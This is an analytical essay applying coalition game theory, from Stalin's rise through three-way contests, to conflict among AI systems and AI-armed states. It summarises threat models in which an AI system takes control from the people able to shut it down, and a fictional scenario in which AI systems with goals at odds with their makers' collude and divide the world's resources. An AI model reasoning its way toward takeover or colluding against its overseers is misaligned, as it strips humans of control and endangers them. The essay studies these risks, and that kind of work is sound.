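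In Polborn and Polborn's account, Stalin first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, Lenin's apparent heir. He then broke with them and allied with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, which gave him exactly four of the seven votes in the Politburo. Trotsky was expelled from the country in 1929, and by the end of 1930 Stalin had removed his three remaining partners from the Politburo.

Zinoviev, Kamenev and Trotsky needed only one more vote to stop Stalin in 1925, but Trotsky stayed out of the dispute. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, after the party had added three men who sided with Stalin to the Politburo. Stalin's control over party appointments made him stronger after each victory, so the coalition values changed during the contest. By the time Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky opposed him, they had three of nine votes.

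The losers of the power struggle in the 1920s at first lost their posts rather than their lives, which may also have made their colleagues more willing to exclude them. In the experiment by Funaki and colleagues, pairs likewise formed more often when the excluded player still received something. Over roughly the next decade, Stalin had five of his six former colleagues killed, and the sixth, Tomsky, killed himself before he could be arrested.

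At least one partner came to fear that he would be next. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, compared Stalin to Genghis Khan and discussed working together against him. But Bukharin had already helped Stalin defeat Kamenev, who no longer had a vote to offer. Bukharin may have knowingly accepted the risk of betrayal, as partners sometimes do in Polborn and Polborn's model, or he may have misjudged Stalin. Polborn and Polborn note that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful member. The core, however, is defined for games in which everyone knows what each coalition can achieve.

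Polborn and Polborn chose the Triumvirate and the Soviet succession to illustrate how coalitions break up, so the two cases cannot show how often this happens. Less dramatic arrangements, such as the one among Brezhnev, Kosygin and Podgorny, attract less attention. These three held the leading Soviet posts from 1965 until 1977, when Brezhnev forced Podgorny out and replaced him as head of state. Kosygin remained prime minister until 1980.

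## What the results imply for conflict among AI systems and states armed with AI

No published work appears to derive an empty core for armed conflict among AI systems. The results so far come from general models of war, and applying them to AI is an inference. Researchers discuss why bargaining between AI systems might fail, but most of their formal models have two players, and with two players the core is never empty if fighting destroys value.

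*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to build AI with human-level general abilities as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, the two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Sudden breakthroughs in weapons and the chance of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse, while shared dangers such as misuse can give both a reason to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause.

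*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a single AI system and the people who can shut it down. The system takes control if it would lose little enough reward by doing so. For example, if it values each period's reward 1% less than the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period, it gains from a takeover that loses it less than about 49 periods' reward. Saklakov leaves conflicts among several AI systems to future work.

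Independently built systems may also have incompatible standards for a fair deal, and each may be committed to rejecting any deal that falls short of its own. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this problem, because choosing a common standard is itself a bargain that favors one side or the other. This problem differs from an empty core, where no division is safe, because two such systems have many safe divisions but cannot agree on one.

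*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome among agents with partly opposed aims that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. This definition covers wars and ruined fisheries, but it misses part of the danger in a majority contest. If two actors seize the whole prize from a third without wasting anything, no change could help the third without hurting at least one of the other two, so the result does not count as conflict even though the third has lost everything. The paper mentions the theory behind the core only as a way of dividing the gains from joint projects.

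In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated at times, even when peaceful options were available. The models were early ones, and the finding concerns escalation, not whether coalitions could overturn every settlement. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines the core for groups of AI agents, but these agents pool their skills on shared tasks, and the paper leaves open when a core exists.

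The nearest result is in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). The agents in this model are too far apart to interact, but they reason alike, so each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. In one example, three agents who ignore each other's goals get payoffs of 5, 5 and 15. A compromise among all three gives them 6, 6 and 17. But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which leaves agent 3 with 5. No outcome gives agents 1 and 2 at least 8 each and agent 3 at least 15, so the core is empty.

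This result depends on the assumption that agent 3 can count on 15 if it stays out, as if the other two would then stop cooperating. Under a more cautious assumption about what outsiders would do, Treutlein proves that a core always exists when each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents. The example is only an analogy for war, because none of its agents can take anything by force.

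The economist Martin Shubik, whom Laplace Mermoud quotes, wrote that a game with a core "has less potential for social conflict than one without a core". Applying the general models to AI can support a similar claim about the potential for conflict, but not a forecast of war.

### Whether many AI systems are safer than one

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future, and tentatively conclude that several would be safer for humanity. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them, whereas about a tenth of a large population of systems would. Even if most systems did not share human values, people could still have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do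 in international politics. Millidge (2026) similarly argues that AI agents would form coalitions against any one of them that tried to dominate.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that lasting conflict would count against their view, because people could die in wars between AI systems. They do not estimate how likely such conflict is.

The contest models suggest that people's value as coalition partners and the instability of coalitions have the same source. Suppose two AI systems each have 45% of the total strength and people have 10%. If the stronger side always wins, any two of the three can defeat the third. People are then as useful a partner as either AI system, despite their weakness, and could ask for half the prize. But this is the majority contest, so the core is empty, and the two AI systems can also join forces against people.

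People have less leverage when a core exists even though fighting destroys none of the prize. If the odds of winning only match strength (α = 1), the single stable division gives people 10%. If the stronger side always wins and one AI system has 55% of the strength, that system has a veto and the core gives people nothing. People do best when fighting is decisive but destroys much of the prize. If any two of the three are sure to defeat the third but would lose a third of the prize by fighting, the equal split becomes stable and people get a third.

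Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several systems would survive. The first system to become powerful attacks the second, and it succeeds if it can prepare the attack before its rival has caught up and prepared a defense:

attack time < lag time + defense time.

One argument is that having more systems favors defense. An attacker that wants sole control has to defeat every rival, which divides its resources, and each system has more potential attackers to guard against. A system that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself.

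This argument concerns attackers that act alone. In the majority contest, where attackers can join forces, adding contestants makes a settlement harder to protect, because the penalty needed to deter a bare majority rises from a third of the prize towards a half. Having more systems may therefore make it less likely that one system conquers the rest and more likely that a coalition takes a minority's share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. Their main reason is a commitment problem rather than an empty core, since a leader that has accepted concessions could still attack later.

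### A scenario with a three-way division

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional race among four companies ends in a bargain among three AI systems. Elaris Labs absorbs another American company, NeuroMorph, whose shareholders receive 40% of the merged firm. The US government then has the leading American company, OpenBrain, sell most of its computing power to Elaris. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's system, Agent-4, has allied with China's leading system. Both have goals that conflict with their makers', and they combine their operations so closely that each depends on the other.

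By the end of 2027, Elaris's system Elara-3, with the United States and its allies, faces Agent-4 and an improved version of the Chinese system, Deep-2. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of the resources of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 and the people it serves will get 25%. Deep-2 gets twice as much as its partner, Agent-4, because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

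The systems reach this division as two blocs, so Fearon's argument for two rivals applies. Elara-3's bloc would probably win a war, so if it cared only about its average share, it would accept 25% only if its losses from fighting would be worth more than a quarter of the prize. In the scenario, it accepts because it is reluctant to cause destruction and dislikes risk.

The division looks less secure if the blocs can break up. Elara-3 could offer Agent-4 more than 25% to change sides, since the two hold only half the prize between them. If they were certain to defeat Deep-2, the division would be safe from them only if fighting destroyed at least half the prize, compared with a third for an equal split. The scenario contains no such offer, possibly because Agent-4 could not trust a much stronger partner to keep its promise after the victory.

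The scenario is an illustration, not evidence of what would happen. Its author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful ending partly because it was easier to model. In an attached comment, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the path to a grand treaty is somewhat too fast and too optimistic.

### Decisiveness, cost and defense

AI could make victory more decisive if a small lead in technology let one side disable the other before it could respond. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model is the extreme case, in which an attack that comes a day before the defense is ready always succeeds. Root's "wonder weapons" would have a similar effect. But these are assumptions, and nobody has measured how AI changes α in a real war.

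Millidge expects rivals to keep pace because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to expand and the gaps between competitors are small. This would make a single dominant system less likely, but it would also leave the rivals closer to equal in strength. Deterring two rivals from joining against a third usually takes the prospect of heavier losses from fighting when all three are equal than when their strengths differ.

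Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than cyberdefense, coercion could also require fewer resources, become more widespread and be harder to detect. Attacks that are hard to trace are also hard to punish, so a penalty that seems sufficient in theory may rarely apply.

The table applies the thresholds for three equal actors to an invented example. At the start, α is 2 and any pair that attacks suffers combined losses equal to 0.15 of the prize.

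| Change | Joint cost that would restore a core | Actual joint cost | Core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.15 | Yes |
| AI halves the cost of fighting | 0.133 | 0.075 | No |
| AI raises α from 2 to 3 | 0.222 | 0.15 | No |
| AI raises α to 3 and doubles the defender's odds | 0.133 | 0.15 | Yes |
| AI halves the cost and doubles the defender's odds | 0 | 0.075 | Yes |

A strong enough defense can therefore offset either of the other two changes. Whether AI will favor defense is uncertain even in cybersecurity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that this depends on how much both sides invest. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. If both search thoroughly, the defender can fix nearly every flaw the attacker might use. This reasoning may not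 apply to missiles, drones, or the seizure of data centers.

Limiting resources could also favor defense. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time to prepare and a defense takes 50, but the defender starts 51 units later, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both sides' preparations take 50% longer, the attack is ready at 150 and the defense at 126. But the defender's lag might grow beyond 51 units if the same scarcity also slows the system that is trying to catch up.

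### Promises that bind

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps parties cooperate but also makes threats more effective. In a contest among three actors, its effect depends on which actors can make binding commitments to which others.

If only pairs can make binding promises, the actor left out loses a protection. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe because the weaker partner in any pair expects the stronger one to betray it. Once the two strongest members can bind themselves to divide the prize in proportion to their power, both gain by eliminating the weakest. If all three can bind themselves, they can agree to keep the peace, but only if they do so before two of them sign a separate pact.

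Each actor could also promise never to join an attack. Two such promises would be enough to protect three equal actors who cannot win alone, because every pair would then include someone who refuses. If it takes m of n actors to win, n − m + 1 promises are enough. A contest that takes 51 of 101 actors to win would need 51 promises, while one that takes 9 of 10 would need only 2.

An actor that makes this promise alone puts itself in danger, since the other two can then ally only with each other. A conditional promise, which takes effect only when enough others have made it, would avoid that. AI systems might be able to verify such promises by reading each other's code or running copies of each other, though Hammond and colleagues note that these ideas have yet to find practical use. Even if verification worked, two systems able to bind themselves to peace could just as easily bind themselves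 to seize the prize, and once they have paired up, they gain more from seizing it than from peace.

Hammond and colleagues also warn of commitment races, in which parties bind themselves to incompatible positions. If all three actors in a majority contest commit to fight unless they each get half the prize, at least one of them must fight. Hammond and colleagues suggest studying commitments that parties can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Such commitments would reduce the danger of rigid demands, but if members can renegotiate a pact, an excluded actor can break it up with a better offer.

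### Mergers

A merger prevents betrayal by turning partners into a single actor. If two of three actors merge permanently, only two rivals remain, so a core exists. The merged pair can defeat the third actor, so the third actor may get very little in the resulting peace.

With more actors, partial mergers may achieve nothing. The table covers a case in which any three of five equal AI systems can win. It uses Montero and Possajennikov's model to show how much each original system could demand as a member of the winning side.

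| Strength of each bloc | Penalty that restores a core | Demand per system in a merged bloc | Demand of a system on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2/5 | – | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first merger changes neither the penalty nor the demands. The second merger hurts all the merged systems, because each pair is now no more useful as a partner than the one unmerged system. The core is non-empty only when a bloc can win by itself, and that bloc then gets the whole prize.

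If all five merged, there would be nobody left to exclude. Torges prefers a single joint system to separate systems with compatible ways of bargaining, because it removes the need to bargain and is harder to abandon. But the developers would have to agree on its goals and run it together, and Torges expects the difficulty of this to rise faster with the number of developers than the difficulty of agreeing on common standards. Torges also knows of no historical case in which rivals merged to solve such a coordination problem. Compatible standards are a weaker remedy here, because they help systems choose among safe divisions but cannot create one if the core is empty.

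### Copies and the number of actors

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can easily copy an AI system and run millions of instances. In an analysis of the core, an instance counts as a separate actor only if it can act on aims of its own. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, more than a dozen governments run copies of the AI system Agent-4, but the copies pursue the same goals and negotiate as one party, so counting each government as an actor would describe a very different contest.

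Copies of an AI system that act together add to one actor's strength only if they have hardware to run on. If the copies serve different owners, or their goals diverge, a contest between two rivals can become a contest among three or more with an empty core. An agreement that gave every system an equal share would also encourage copying. If one of three equal actors registered as two, it would receive half the prize instead of a third.

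AI systems that are near-copies of one another may be more peaceful. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing near-copies of itself should expect them to choose as it does. In the opening example, if the three powers were identical systems, each could reason that if it looks for a partner against the third, the others will do the same. Each pair would then be equally likely to form, and each system would expect slightly less than the one-third share it already has. This argument is no longer persuasive once timing or location makes one pair more likely than the others, because the members of that pair no longer face the same risk of being left out. Treutlein's example also shows that agents who reason this way may cooperate with only some of the others.

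### Vetoes and penalties for attack

A veto can restore a core, but a council seat does not give an actor a real veto if the others can win by force without that actor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council and would each check compliance independently. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI development might join the council later. Their leverage would matter more to the core than their seats, because a state that controlled something essential to every advanced AI system, and could withhold it even under attack, would have a real veto.

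When some actors hold vetoes, the core gives them the whole prize, so everyone else has a reason to look for a way around the veto. If they succeed, the core becomes empty again. *Links Are Not Enough* finds that raising the target of a trade agreement never reduces the number of indispensable countries and can increase it. The core is empty for easy targets but becomes non-empty once the target is demanding enough. If the same holds for AI treaties, a stricter treaty would be more stable once in force but harder to conclude, because each indispensable state could block it.

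Larger losses from attacking can also restore a core, without requiring an unequal division. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest increasing what an attacker loses if its attack fails, for example through trade it would forfeit. They expect this loss to grow with the number of AI systems, since more of them could impose sanctions.

But penalties for failure do little when attacks rarely fail. If two of three equal actors pay a penalty only when they lose, the penalty has to be at least

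(2^α − 2)/3

of the prize to protect an equal split. That is two-thirds of the prize at α = 2, twice the prize at α = 3 and ten times the prize at α = 5. As victory becomes certain, no penalty for failure is large enough.

A successful attack must therefore also bring losses for the attackers, although they may have defeated everyone who could punish them. One answer is for the victim to have systems that can retaliate even after its defeat. If any two of three actors are sure to defeat the third, these systems would have to be able to destroy a third of the prize or impose an equal loss on the attackers. Hammond and colleagues give as a precedent the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which guaranteed a nuclear launch even if the leadership was dead or incapacitated. They also cite, as a warning, a 2003 incident in which an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane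 and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

### Joint enforcement and early agreements

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers an enforcer that the great powers would build together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems. If the enforcer could defeat any coalition that broke the agreement, no coalition could expect to gain by force, and the agreed division would be in the core.

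The usual objection is that the enforcer becomes the greatest prize, because if two of the three powers captured it, they could impose any division they liked. Forethought replies that a jointly designed AI enforcer could in principle be easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. Even so, the powers would need protection while they built it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three systems design an enforcer called Consensus-1, but it takes almost a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until the chips begin to arrive, the parties rely on inspections and surveillance, and at first they shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

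Forethought also argues that rival powers should agree to share future resources early, while they are still uncertain who will win. In its example, either the United States or China will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. At even odds, each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. If one side has a 99% chance of winning, only 879 units remain.

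This example has only two powers, but the same payoffs can be applied to three equal powers who could each have a third of the resources, or 3,333 units. If two of them were certain to defeat the third, they would gain by attacking and taking 5,000 each, so the core would be empty however much they disliked risk. If they might lose, they would attack only if their chance of victory was above 95%. When fighting costs nothing, the equal split is therefore safe up to an α of about 4.3, compared with 1 for actors who care only about their average share.

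Caution of this kind could protect a settlement against all except the most decisive attacks, but AI systems may not be as cautious. Torges expects them to be less averse to losses than people and more sensitive to how much is at stake. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are willing to risk destruction for the chance to control the world. Handing decisions to such systems could empty the core even if weapons and costs stayed the same.

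Early agreements also need enforcement. One of Forethought's proposals is for two powers to grow in step, so that neither can overwhelm the other, and to retaliate against small violations. Balanced growth does not protect three powers in the same way, because if they stay equal, any two combined will always be twice as strong as the third. Forethought also considers agreements that expire, which limit the damage from a bad decision, but both sides might then race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

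Forethought's main worry about early agreements is that people would make lasting decisions before they understood what they were giving up. Agreements with more parties also risk one of them refusing to sign unless it gets better terms. Two of three powers could respond by signing without the third, but that would create the kind of pact the agreement should prevent.
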